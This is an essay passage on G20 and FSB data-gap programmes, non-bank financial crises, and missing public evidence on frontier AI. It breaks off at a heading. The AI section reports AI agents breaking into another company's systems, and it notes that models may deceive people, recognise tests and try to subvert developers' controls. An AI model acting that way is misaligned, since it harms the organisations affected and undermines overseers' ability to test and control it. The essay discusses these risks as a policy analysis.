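The G20's interests have changed. The United States held the presidency in 2026 and chose deregulation, abundant energy and innovative technology as its three themes, according to the Center for Global Development's *What the Data Show about the G20’s Progress on Care* (2026). Finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. The chair's statement (US Treasury, 2026) focused on economic growth, and its priorities included productivity, global imbalances, sovereign debt and digital assets. Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the US agenda, complained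 that the presidency had "streamlined" climate and inequality out of the discussions.

Nine of the fourteen recommendations concern climate or the distribution of income and wealth. There is no evidence that the G20 has withdrawn its support for them, and statisticians do much of the work and can continue without attention from ministers. But that attention was part of the reason the second phase succeeded, and the officials who run the DGI had already warned in Cape Town that changing policy priorities might reduce governments' engagement. Any list that takes its subjects from the political agenda runs this risk, since the agenda can change before the data arrive.

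The Asheville meeting also showed how a request for new data can cause a dispute. The G20 Research Group reports that the US draft called on the IMF and the OECD to improve the data needed to analyse "non-market policies", which the draft blamed for worsening trade imbalances. China objected to that passage, among many others. Countries can agree more easily to measure a problem they all share than to collect figures that one of them expects to be used against it.

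AI is not on the list, and nobody appears to have proposed adding it. CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026) reports that the ministers and governors meeting in Asheville named AI among the technologies that could significantly affect economic growth. Statisticians have mostly discussed it as a tool. Mampho Modise, deputy governor of South Africa's central bank, told the Cape Town conference that AI could help to close statistical gaps. The programme for an IMF (2026) forum on economic measurement in November 2026 included a session on what AI tools could add to official statistics.

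## Shadow banking data and later market crises, 2011 to 2026

Shadow banking is a fair test of whether listing a data gap leads to closing it, because the G20's list has included the problem in some form since 2009. In 2015, DGI-2 removed the recommendation on system-wide leverage and maturity mismatch and added an item on shadow banking. The recommendation on large non-bank institutions has not yet produced a reporting template.

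Non-banks have meanwhile come to hold more financial assets than banks. At the end of 2024 they held $256.8 trillion, or 51 percent of the world total, compared with 38 percent for banks, according to the FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025). Their assets grew by 9.4 percent that year, twice as fast as those of banks.

### Narrowing $257 trillion to $76 trillion

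The report is the fifteenth in a yearly series that began in 2011. It covers 29 jurisdictions that together produce more than 90 percent of world GDP, and its method has two steps.

Authorities first add up the assets of every financial institution that is not a bank, a central bank or a public body. The total is deliberately broad so that it should include any new kind of lender. Authorities then pick out the institutions whose lending carries bank-like risks. These institutions may fund long-term or hard-to-sell assets with money that investors can withdraw quickly, borrow heavily, or take on credit risk that the original lender has only partly passed on. Authorities exclude a pension fund that simply holds shares, but they keep a money market fund because its investors can withdraw their money at short notice.

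The FSB calls the result the "narrow measure". At the end of 2024 it came to $76.3 trillion, about 30 percent of the broad total.

| Activity | Typical institutions | Assets, $ trillion | Growth in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds whose investors might all leave at once | Money market funds, bond funds, some hedge funds | 58.1 | 15.1% |
| Lending that depends on short-term funding | Finance and leasing companies | 6.1 | 5.5% |
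| Trading that depends on short-term funding | Broker-dealers | 4.9 | 5.8% |
| Guaranteeing other people's credit | Monoline and credit insurers | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Securitisation | Vehicles that hold pools of loans | 5.3 | 4.3% |
| Not allocated | Other financial firms | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| **Total** | | **76.3** | **12.7%** |

The monoline insurers, which many banks relied on before 2008, are in the smallest row of the table. An insurer's assets are small compared with what it guarantees, so it looks negligible in a table of assets. The same is true of any firm that takes its risks through derivatives.

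The narrow measure may overstate the danger because the FSB tells authorities to ignore existing safeguards when they classify institutions. It may also miss risks that are unlike those of banks.

Most of the figures come from national balance sheets by sector, which Recommendation 15 set out to improve, so the DGI probably deserves some credit for the coverage. But the figures are slow to appear. The FSB published the end-2024 totals on 16 December 2025. They are also aggregates, so they show that hedge fund assets grew by 19.2 percent in 2024 and that funds in the Cayman Islands accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase, but not which funds held the same positions or which banks had lent to them. The FSB can now estimate the size of shadow banking reasonably well, but it knows much less about who would lose money if part of it failed.

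### The late data on securities financing

Some of that second answer lies in securities financing transactions, which are loans of cash against securities or of securities against cash. The most common is the repo. In a hypothetical example, a hedge fund sells a bank $100 million of government bonds for $98 million and agrees to buy them back the next day for slightly more. The $2 million difference, called the haircut, protects the bank if the bonds lose value. When haircuts shrink, a fund can borrow more with the same capital. Regular data on volumes, haircuts and maturities would therefore show leverage building up, as requested in the 2009 list.

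The FSB published standards for a worldwide data collection in 2015 and planned to start collecting at the end of 2018. National authorities would collect data from firms in their own markets and pass on totals. During the pandemic, the FSB's *Addressing Data Gaps* put the recommendation on these data first among those in serious difficulty. The pandemic can explain only part of the delay, since the planned starting date had passed before the pandemic began.

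A global total also depends on each country collecting its own data. The European Union began requiring reports of individual transactions in July 2020. The United States did not regularly collect data on repos arranged directly between dealers and their clients, without a clearing house, until December 2024. Hedge funds do much of their borrowing through these repos.

In February 2026 the FSB estimated that about $16 trillion of repo backed by government bonds was outstanding at the end of 2024 (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB warns of financial stability challenges in repo markets*, 2026). The FSB (2026) still listed "closing data gaps" among the measures it wanted authorities to consider.

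### March 2020

The first large test came in March 2020, while this collection was still incomplete. As the pandemic spread, investors around the world rushed to raise cash. Frightened investors usually buy US government bonds, but this time foreign holders, bond funds and hedge funds sold them at once, and dealers could not absorb the sales. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of the bonds in about a month to get the market working again.

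Officials could see prices, trading conditions and withdrawals from money market funds almost immediately, but they learned about hedge funds much more slowly. Large American hedge fund managers report their positions to the SEC on a confidential form within 60 days of each quarter's end, so the figures for the end of March were due at the end of May.

Researchers with access to those forms later found that hedge funds' gross exposure to US government bonds had doubled in about two years, to $2.4 trillion in February 2020. The increase was slow enough that officials already held filings showing much of it. Reporting delays made it hard to follow the sales as they happened, but they don't explain why nobody had acted on the growth in positions during 2018 and 2019.

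The FSB's review that November blamed a combination of sudden demand for cash, calls for more collateral on derivatives, heavy borrowing by investors, and dealers' limited capacity. Most of these were forms of leverage or maturity mismatch, which had been a top priority in 2009.

Better data would probably not have changed the Federal Reserve's main decision, because it could see that the market was failing without knowing exactly who was selling. Better data might have helped it buy less or direct its support more precisely. The data would have helped more earlier, if regulators had used them to limit the borrowing.

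### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a family office that invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. It took most of its positions through total return swaps. In these contracts, a bank typically buys shares and passes the gains and losses on to its client, who pays a fee and hands over collateral worth only part of the position. According to US prosecutors, Archegos built up more than $160 billion of positions on about $35 billion of capital, concentrated in a small number of companies. When some of the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for collateral. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

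As with the monolines before 2008, each bank could see only its own swaps with Archegos, not the total. Archegos also lied to the banks about its holdings, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. Public records of large shareholdings didn't reveal Archegos's positions because the banks owned the shares. As a family office, Archegos was exempt from the confidential form that hedge fund managers file. American rules on reporting swaps on individual shares took effect only in November 2021.

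The 2009 recommendations on links between institutions and on large non-banks covered this kind of problem. By 2021 the hub in Basel was collecting data on the largest counterparties of several banks that lost money on Archegos. Its members have not said whether Archegos appeared in the reports. It could easily have been missing, because the hub's original formula ranked counterparties by the bank's potential loss on derivatives instead of the size of the position. Credit Suisse had more than $20 billion of positions with Archegos, but a model that counts the collateral and assumes an orderly sale of the shares would put the potential loss far lower.

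Other evidence suggests that people neglected information they already had. A law firm that investigated for Credit Suisse's board found that the bank's staff had seen repeated warning signs about Archegos and had not dealt with them. The EU's securities regulator later traced a good part of Archegos's positions in derivatives reports that European authorities already received. Officials could have run that analysis before Archegos collapsed, but they would have needed a reason to look up a family office that few of them had heard of.

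### British pension funds

The 2022 crisis involved British pension schemes, which are much more ordinary institutions. Many of them owe fixed pensions for decades, and the value of those obligations rises when interest rates fall. To protect themselves, they invested in funds that borrowed money to buy more government bonds, known as gilts, a practice called liability-driven investment.

Suppose such a fund has £30 million of capital from its investors, borrows £70 million and holds £100 million of gilts (invented figures). Its assets are 3.3 times its capital. If the price of gilts falls by a fifth, its gilts are worth £80 million, it still owes £70 million and its capital is down to £10 million, so the ratio rises to 8. To bring the ratio back to 3.3, the fund must sell about £47 million of gilts or persuade the pension schemes to put in more money. If many funds sell together, the price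 falls again and they all have to sell more.

This began after the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September 2022. The Bank of England started buying gilts five days later and had bought £19.3 billion of them by mid-October.

The authorities knew that pension schemes borrowed. The Bank had looked at the risk in 2018, and the Pensions Regulator had surveyed large schemes in 2019. But they had no regular figures on how large a fall in gilt prices each fund could survive, and many of the pooled funds that smaller schemes used were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, under other supervisors. The Bank learned from several fund managers on 27 September how close the funds were to collapse. Parliamentary committees later criticised the Pensions Regulator for knowing too little about the schemes' borrowing.

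In principle the 2009 leverage item covered this gap, but it had come off the list seven years earlier. A register of the largest counterparties might not have helped either, because the danger came from many similar funds doing the same thing, which fits Borio's image of a tsunami better than the image of dominoes.

It is also the clearest case among these crises of information changing a decision. The managers' warning led the Bank to intervene the next morning, but the warning came through personal contact with firms, not from any statistical collection. In March 2023 the Bank's financial policy committee recommended that the funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. The 2018 and 2019 work had not produced a comparable rule.

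### The Treasury basis trade

Hedge funds were among the sellers in March 2020 partly because of a trade that has since returned on a large scale. A bond future is a contract to deliver a government bond later at a price fixed now. When the future is slightly more expensive than the bond, a fund can buy the bond, sell the future and collect the difference at delivery.

The difference is tiny, so the fund borrows. In the repo example above, it puts up $2 million to hold $100 million of bonds. If it earns $50,000 in three months after interest, that is 0.05 percent of the position but 2.5 percent of its own money. The danger is that lenders will raise the haircut. If it goes from 2 to 4 percent, the fund must find another $2 million or sell half its bonds. The example leaves out the collateral that the fund must also post on the future. Like the negative basis trade of the mid-2000s, this trade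 looks almost free of risk and is worth doing only on a large scale.

Bloomberg Government's *Leveraged Bond Trades Need More Scrutiny for Risk, FSB Warns* (2026) reported that the FSB put hedge funds' total cash borrowing in repo markets at about $3 trillion in February 2026. That total is roughly a quarter of their assets and includes borrowing for trades other than the basis trade. No comparable worldwide figure exists for the basis trade alone. Funds often borrow from several banks and use structures in places such as the Cayman Islands, so a single bank or supervisor may see only a fraction of a fund's position.

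In 2025 the FSB set up a Nonbank Data Task Force under Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. The FSB's July workplan for the task force grouped the problems with nonbank data under four questions: whether the data exist and firms report them, how good they are, how authorities use them, and whether authorities can share them. The task force chose leveraged trading in government bonds as a test case and promised a report by mid-2026.

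It missed the date. Hedgeweek's *Global regulators target hedge fund leverage in sovereign bond markets*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting from November 2026, attributes the delay to inconsistent definitions, a shortage of data and legal limits on sharing information across borders. *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* (Wood, 2026) also cites the rules on sharing. An FSB spokesperson said the law also restricts new data collection, according to *The Financial Stability Board Is Preparing a Consultation* (2026). In mid-November the FSB was expected to open a public consultation within weeks. FSB consultations usually last 60 days, so the work will probably run into 2027.

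This seems to conflict with Hsu's remark in 2023 that better data had made the trade visible, but both accounts may be right. American officials receive confidential reports from many of the managers involved and can study the US market in some detail. But the task force wants a consistent measure across countries, and the Central Bank of Ireland has warned that it cannot reliably identify these trades even among Irish hedge funds.

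According to the FSB (2025), one of the task force's three aims was to explore "whether and how" authorities could share information to reduce serious threats. Bank supervisors had already decided to share information on their largest banks when they set up the hub, but seventeen years after the first list, authorities are still discussing whether to do so for hedge funds.

### Private credit

Private credit is lending to companies by investment funds and other non-banks on privately negotiated terms. It was a much smaller business in 2009, and the list did not mention it. The recommendation on large non-banks might have covered the biggest managers, but it concerned their international exposures and went no further than a study.

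In 2025 the FSB asked authorities to look for private credit in their own statistics. Those that could answer found about $0.5 trillion, a quarter to a third of the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in commercial estimates. The shortfall is partly due to which authorities replied. The eight jurisdictions that broke down their estimates by type of lender do not include the United States, which has about half the market.

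The remaining problems arose because no country in the exercise had a standard definition of private credit in its statistical reports. An authority might know that a fund held a loan but not whether the fund had made the loan itself or bought it from a bank. A loan bought from a bank would not count as private credit.

Most private credit also falls outside the narrow measure because, unlike banks, the funds have traditionally locked up investors' money for years and borrowed little at short term. Excluding them was reasonable when the FSB designed the measure, but the business is changing. About a fifth of private credit funds in the euro area now let investors withdraw money, and three-quarters of those allow it at least monthly. In early 2026, investors in several funds asked to withdraw more than the funds' limits allowed. The limit was often 5 percent of the fund's value per quarter.

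The FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026), published on 6 May, examined the links with banks more closely. Data from FSB members covered about $220 billion of drawn and undrawn bank credit lines to private credit funds, but commercial data suggest the total could be more than twice that. Both amounts are small relative to the banks' size. Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks’ Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026) reports the FSB's estimate that the exposure is below 0.5 percent of total bank assets. These credit lines alone therefore seem unlikely to cause a system-wide disaster, though the FSB warned about indirect links that the estimate leaves out.

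Two American bankruptcies in late 2025 illustrated those links. First Brands made car parts, and Tricolor sold and financed used cars. Some banks had lent to the companies directly, to private credit funds that had also lent to them, and to other investors with exposure to the companies. Insurers had guaranteed some of the debts. The creditors came from 11 jurisdictions, and the FSB found that several of the connections became fully apparent only when the companies defaulted. Fraud seems to have played some part, and the companies had kept some borrowing off their balance sheets, so even a careful lender could not easily work out their total debt. Markets absorbed the losses without much strain.

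Under European reporting rules, supervisors could not have added up such debts themselves. A fund manager names only the five largest instruments in which a fund trades. Many private loans have no standard identifier, so an analyst cannot match different funds' loans to the same borrower. The reports also cover only the first layer of investment, even if a fund invests through other funds. The European Central Bank lacks access to these reports and uses a commercial database instead. American authorities have figures on the types of credit line that banks give to private credit funds, but restrictions limited what they could share with the FSB.

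Alongside the report, the FSB (2026) urged authorities to close the data gaps, agree on definitions and share what they learn as supervisors. The report lists 23 core measures for authorities to track, including the funds' borrowing and the share held by retail investors. It leaves the methods of calculation and any warning thresholds for later work. According to the report, AI-related deals made up 34 percent of private credit deals in 2025, against an average of 17 percent over the previous five years. A fall in that sector could therefore hurt many funds at once, which is a reason not to wait too long. But the task force's delay on hedge funds has pushed back its work on private credit, which is now unlikely to begin before 2027.

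### Did the data change any decisions?

*Addressing Data Gaps* makes the strongest official claim for the DGI, which is that it "has proven its value" in the pandemic by giving policymakers better information on risks and on links between sectors and countries. The claim is plausible, since officials in 2020 had property prices, securities statistics and sector accounts that many countries lacked in 2009. But the document comes from one of the bodies that ran the programme, and it does not name a decision that the data changed.

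Indonesia comes closest to such a case because it used residential property prices in setting a specific rule, its mortgage limits. However, the published account does not say whether the limits would have been different without that data. In the five market episodes, the known decisions rested mostly on market prices, confidential reports that national regulators already collected, or direct contact with firms.

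The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found in *Behind the Scenes with Data at the IMF* (2016) that the data countries supplied had improved markedly over time, but that data problems had still sometimes harmed the IMF's monitoring and lending. The evaluation covered the IMF's handling of data in general, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the DGI. It also predates all five episodes.

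Moschella and Clegg made a more basic criticism in 2013. They argued that international organisations have to turn a complicated world into manageable problems, and that the data they choose to collect reflect what they already believe. At the IMF, they argued, the dominant belief was that markets are stable if participants have good information. On that view, the remedy for a crisis is more data, not tighter regulation, which would explain why the IMF has responded to one crisis after another with a "data rush". Using a distinction from the political scientists Ernst and Peter Haas, they classed the DGI as adaptation, in which an organisation adds new tasks to old routines, rather than learning, in which a crisis makes it re-examine its beliefs about what works.

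The criticism is too strong as a description of everything that followed 2008, because the same governments also made banks hold more capital and moved many derivatives to clearing houses. It also underrates the problem of missing data, since no regulator could have limited Archegos's total position without first knowing what it was. But it fits the history of non-bank leverage fairly well. American officials had figures on hedge funds' growing positions before March 2020, and British officials had studied pension funds' borrowing before 2022, but this knowledge did not lead to firm limits in time in either case.

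The FSB's focus may be shifting further towards data. In July 2025 it issued recommendations on leverage among non-banks and said its work was shifting from making policy to monitoring risks and dealing with data problems (FSB, 2025). The recommendations let each country choose and calibrate its own policy measures, so even if the task force agrees in 2027 on a consistent way to measure hedge funds' borrowing, national authorities will still have to decide how much is too much.

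## What is missing from public evidence on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

The FSB has already found gaps in the data on AI in finance. In November 2024 it warned that banks and other financial firms might come to rely on the same few suppliers of AI models, cloud computing and chips, and it called for better information on how firms use AI. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, which the FSB published in October 2025, found that national authorities' monitoring was still at an early stage and that they struggled to compare results because they had no common definitions. The FSB suggested indicators for them to track and encouraged them to align their terms.

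The worry about shared suppliers is a version of the monoline problem, since no bank can tell from its own records how many others depend on the same model. But even a complete table of banks and their AI suppliers would not show how likely a model is to fail. A bank can report which model it uses and for what purpose, but not test results that the developer hasn't shared. Financial supervisors' powers mostly cover only the firms they regulate, although the EU and the UK now let them oversee some critical technology suppliers.

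### What the international assessments work from

Two international bodies try to assess the evidence on frontier AI as a whole. Governments commissioned the older one at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The latest edition of its report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

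The report synthesizes existing research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it and could correct mistakes, but the published account of the process does not mention any right for the writers to see unpublished data. The writers often had to rely on companies' own descriptions of their internal practices. Their examples of threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might misuse a model) come from documents by Meta and Anthropic.

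The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. It published a *Preliminary Report* (2026) in July and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. The UN does not review or approve its findings, which protects the panel from governments that might dislike them. But its mandate is to assess existing research, and it has no power to make a company answer questions.

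Governments are not much better placed, according to the panel. Developers design most of the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures that the law requires.

The panel's first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerned an incident in mid-2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel worked from the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the research organisation METR, and wider research. It could choose this incident only because the companies had made it public.

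Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the brief's explanation, arguing that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They also criticised the panel as opaque. The first charge is somewhat overstated, since the panel said in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But outsiders would need OpenAI's internal records to settle how much weight each explanation deserves. Training records might show how the agents came to behave as they did, and emails and meeting notes might show what managers knew.

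The brief also observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Hsu's colleagues put banks in the rows of their table and insurers in the columns for the same reason.

Both bodies also have trouble keeping up. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed mathematics problems that need novel insight among the things AI could not do. By July, *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, was covering the solution of a longstanding open problem (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Researchers could see that change because AI companies like to announce such results, but the companies have less reason to announce a failed safety test.

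### The gaps that each assessment names

The clearest evidence gap identified in the *International AI Safety Report* concerns how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy their most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues single out internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work, often before or without releasing it. They found limited and inconsistent disclosure on training data, agents, evaluations and safety, though they accept that companies sometimes need secrecy to protect their intellectual property.

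They also point to gaps in the evidence on AI's effects. Researchers have documented many cases of AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but have little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Without more incident reporting, nobody can tell how well companies' safety practices work.

The UN panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The table's last column adds examples of relevant evidence that developers may hold, which the panel's list does not include.

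| Area | What the panel cannot yet establish | Evidence developers may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether gains on single tasks add up to gains for the whole economy | Which tasks customers use models for |
| Jobs | The overall effect on employment | The same records, by occupation |
| Chemical and biological misuse | The extent of the risk, and when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic | Unpublished tests, and requests that safeguards blocked |
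| Environment | Energy, water, emissions and waste over the whole life of a system | Electricity and water use for each model |
| Supply chain | The full effects of mining, chip-making, data labelling and disposal | Contracts with suppliers |
| Governance | Whether rules and commitments work | Cases where a safety policy changed a decision |
| Individuals and society | Cumulative effects on autonomy, culture and civic life | Long-term patterns of use |

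Developers could probably help with all seven, but more with some than with others. Employers and statistical offices hold most of the evidence on jobs, but developers' own tests may be among the best evidence available on biological misuse.

The UN panel's list is much less practical than the G20's 2009 list. The G20's list named bodies to do the work, and the action plan that followed gave each recommendation a timetable. The panel does not say who holds the missing evidence, who should collect it or by when. It describes its seven areas as examples, and its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, so it may never go further. It also leaves its finding about test data off the list, although that finding identifies something a government could request.

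Some of the missing evidence does not exist anywhere. The panel warns that models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and that many tests have become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Models can also deceive people, and may recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a developer's files show that a model refused to help with a dangerous request in 98 of 100 tests. If the model could tell that these were tests, the result would be weak evidence of how it would respond to a real user, even if the developer released the files.

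The 2009 list also included both problems of access, such as credit default swaps, and problems of measurement, such as system-wide leverage. If a list of AI gaps did the same, progress would probably come first on access and later on the harder measurement problems.

Outsiders can fill other gaps without a developer's help. A November 2026 brief from the UN panel, summarised in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, reports that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. Countries can test for this with questions written by native speakers.

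The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which covers methods for keeping AI safe, has sections on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem and responding to incidents. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) looks at lawsuits, where one side often needs evidence that an AI company controls. It finds seven sources of advantage for the company, including the model, its data, its documentation, records of its use, computing power and technical tools. Disputes have mostly been about access to the model and, increasingly, the data, but the paper argues that these do not determine how a system behaves. Records of use are the main evidence of its behavior. Governments need these records too, since an institute that can test a model for a week still won't know what millions of users did with it.

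### What developers report, and to whom

Before 2025, nearly all disclosure by AI developers was voluntary. The EU and two American states have since passed laws that require some disclosure, and the EU's requirements for general-purpose models were the first to apply, in August 2025. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Channel | What developers report | Who receives it | Public? | Status |
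|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Technical documentation; for the riskiest models, risk assessments and serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | Mostly not, apart from a summary of training data | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026; code voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Anyone | Yes, with redactions | In force since January 2026 |
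| California's SB 53 | Serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework; serious incidents | Public for the framework; a state office for incidents | Partly | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
| OECD's Hiroshima Process framework | Answers to a questionnaire on managing risk | OECD | Yes | Voluntary, since February 2025 |
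| Testing agreements | Access to models, sometimes before release | Government institutes | Only what the parties publish | Voluntary |
| System cards | Tests, capabilities and safeguards | Anyone | Yes | Mostly at the company's discretion |

The EU's rules apply to general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that may pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice or by other means. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

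California's law puts most of its duties on companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. By default, these companies must send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This partly fills the gap that Bengio and colleagues identified, but the state receives only a summary of the company's own assessment, which is not shared with the public.

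Definitions matter as much as deadlines. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and nobody is hurt, the developer should still report the theft under the EU code as a serious security breach within five days. In California, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, except in a test designed to provoke this. Regulators in California and the EU could therefore count different numbers of incidents at the same company in the same year. The FSB's 2011 draft of the bank template had a similar weakness.

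New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York's new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and is used to receiving confidential reports. Both laws could face legal challenges. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court, though the order does not itself repeal them.

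Chinese developers also answer to their own authorities, and none of the channels in the table gives outsiders access to what those authorities know. Chinese institutions produced 35 of the 107 notable models that the UN panel counts for 2025.

### Testing by agreement

Government institutes can see more than the public because they test the models themselves. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

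These arrangements depend on goodwill, sometimes that of another government. In October 2026 the United States dropped a request that American companies withhold new models from the British institute, according to *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026), which relays a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report. If the account is right, Britain had risked losing early access to the most capable models without any change in British policy or the companies' wishes. Bank supervisors are in a stronger position because each has legal power over its own banks, whatever other members of the hub decide.

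The American government can also get early access by asking. At its request, OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess its capabilities, then released it to the public on 9 July 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, compare this with an earlier directive to Anthropic to restrict two models because of concerns about hacking. These steps show that a government can act on a model before its general release, but they give everyone else little evidence. Hiscott and colleagues also report that the White House later announced a framework for evaluating frontier models and decided not to publish it. Researchers therefore can't tell which risks it covers or which tests it leaves out.

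The system cards that companies publish with their models often contain useful test results. Twelve companies also published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing what they plan to do as their models become more capable. But the UN panel points out that developers set their own thresholds for restricting a model, without standard tests or outside verification. One company may rate a risk "high" that another would rate "medium", and without a common template readers cannot compare the results.

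### Measuring disclosure

The best-known attempt to measure how much public evidence is missing is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. A foundation model is a large, broadly trained model that can support many products. The index has 100 indicators covering how a company builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses the information.

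| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave IBM 95 out of 100 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. The large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that a middling score spares these companies embarrassment and gives them little reason to improve.

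The averages behind the 18-point fall do not measure the same thing each year, because in 2025 the researchers introduced new indicators and assessed some companies, such as DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. They still concluded that transparency had declined.

A bigger weakness of the index, as a guide to missing evidence on risk, is that it weights all indicators and all companies equally. A company can gain as much from publishing its energy use as from explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities. IBM's creditable score of 95 counts as much toward the average as any other company's, but IBM does not build the most capable models, and its openness is little evidence of what is happening at the companies that do. The index can show that information is public, but it does not test whether the information is correct or would change a decision.

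The DGI's dashboard has some of the same problems, since it also gives one mark to tasks of very different difficulty. An index of AI evidence could avoid one of these problems by starting with the decisions governments need to make and scoring only the data that would inform those decisions.

### What researchers want governments to know

Researchers have gone further than the official assessments in specifying what companies should disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) focuses on "privileged tasks", in which a company uses its own models to do AI research, generate training data, evaluate other models or maintain important systems. The paper proposes that developers disclose what their models can do, how they use them, what safeguards they apply, and how they govern that use.

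Using an AI model to help train and test its successor is risky because errors may carry over. If a flawed model writes training data for its successor and then helps test the successor, the test may miss the flaw that the data introduced. The successor's public system card might not mention the earlier model's role. A government that knew how much of the testing a company had left to its models could ask for a separate check by people.

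*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) addresses the related question of how far AI has taken over AI research. Tests of what a model can do are a poor guide to this, because a company may be slow to use a capable model or may use it in ways the tests do not cover. The paper proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, how research spending is split between people and computing power, and how often AI systems try to subvert the company's controls. Companies could produce much of this data from payroll, accounts and security logs. The FSB similarly tried to limit banks' costs by building on data they already reported.

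The UN panel favours expanding the public incident databases that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain. These databases are useful for harms that journalists and users can see, but they will miss most of what happens inside a company. Developers also cannot monitor how people use models that anyone can download. Companies could publish anonymised usage totals, but the panel notes that they have no common standard for doing so while protecting privacy.

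The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement for computing power. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report large computing clusters and any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of the model's safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a quarterly survey in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department adopted a final rule. California later used the same 10²⁶ threshold. Presidents can quickly start or end a data collection by executive order, and a series that stops after a year or two is of little use for spotting trends.

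Nobody has ranked these proposals or asked the officials who would use the data which items they could do without. The FSB's working group on the largest banks had to justify each request with a concrete example. The internal-deployment proposal could easily meet that requirement, but some of the broader calls for transparency might not, because they include no explanation of how a government would use the information.

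### Borrowing from finance

A few proposals for governing AI borrow from financial regulation. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, called for a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). National authorities would use it to limit the threats that AI poses to international stability. The article also called for a separate scientific body to establish the facts, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The UN's AI panel resembles that scientific body, but there is no AI counterpart to the FSB.

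Bremmer and Suleyman borrowed the FSB's role as a coordinator but not its method of finding missing data. None of the gap lists, reporting rules or research proposals discussed here uses the DGI as a model. The UN panel looked to aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity, mainly for their incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards.

Fields such as air accident investigation offer good advice on investigating failures. An investigator starts from a particular crash and works back to its causes. The DGI also began after a disaster, but it led supervisors to collect regular figures from banks that had not failed. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be regular reports from developers on their internal use of models when nothing had gone wrong. California has begun to collect a little of this information, in summary form, for one state agency.

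## Drawing up a list of missing AI evidence

In 2011 the FSB's working group designed the bank template by asking what data had been missing in the crisis, what a different crisis might require, how better data would improve decisions, and how to limit the cost. Asking the same four questions about frontier AI can produce a list of missing evidence. The example below starts from three events of 2026. It is unofficial, and another group might choose other events or rate the gaps differently.

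### A test that went wrong

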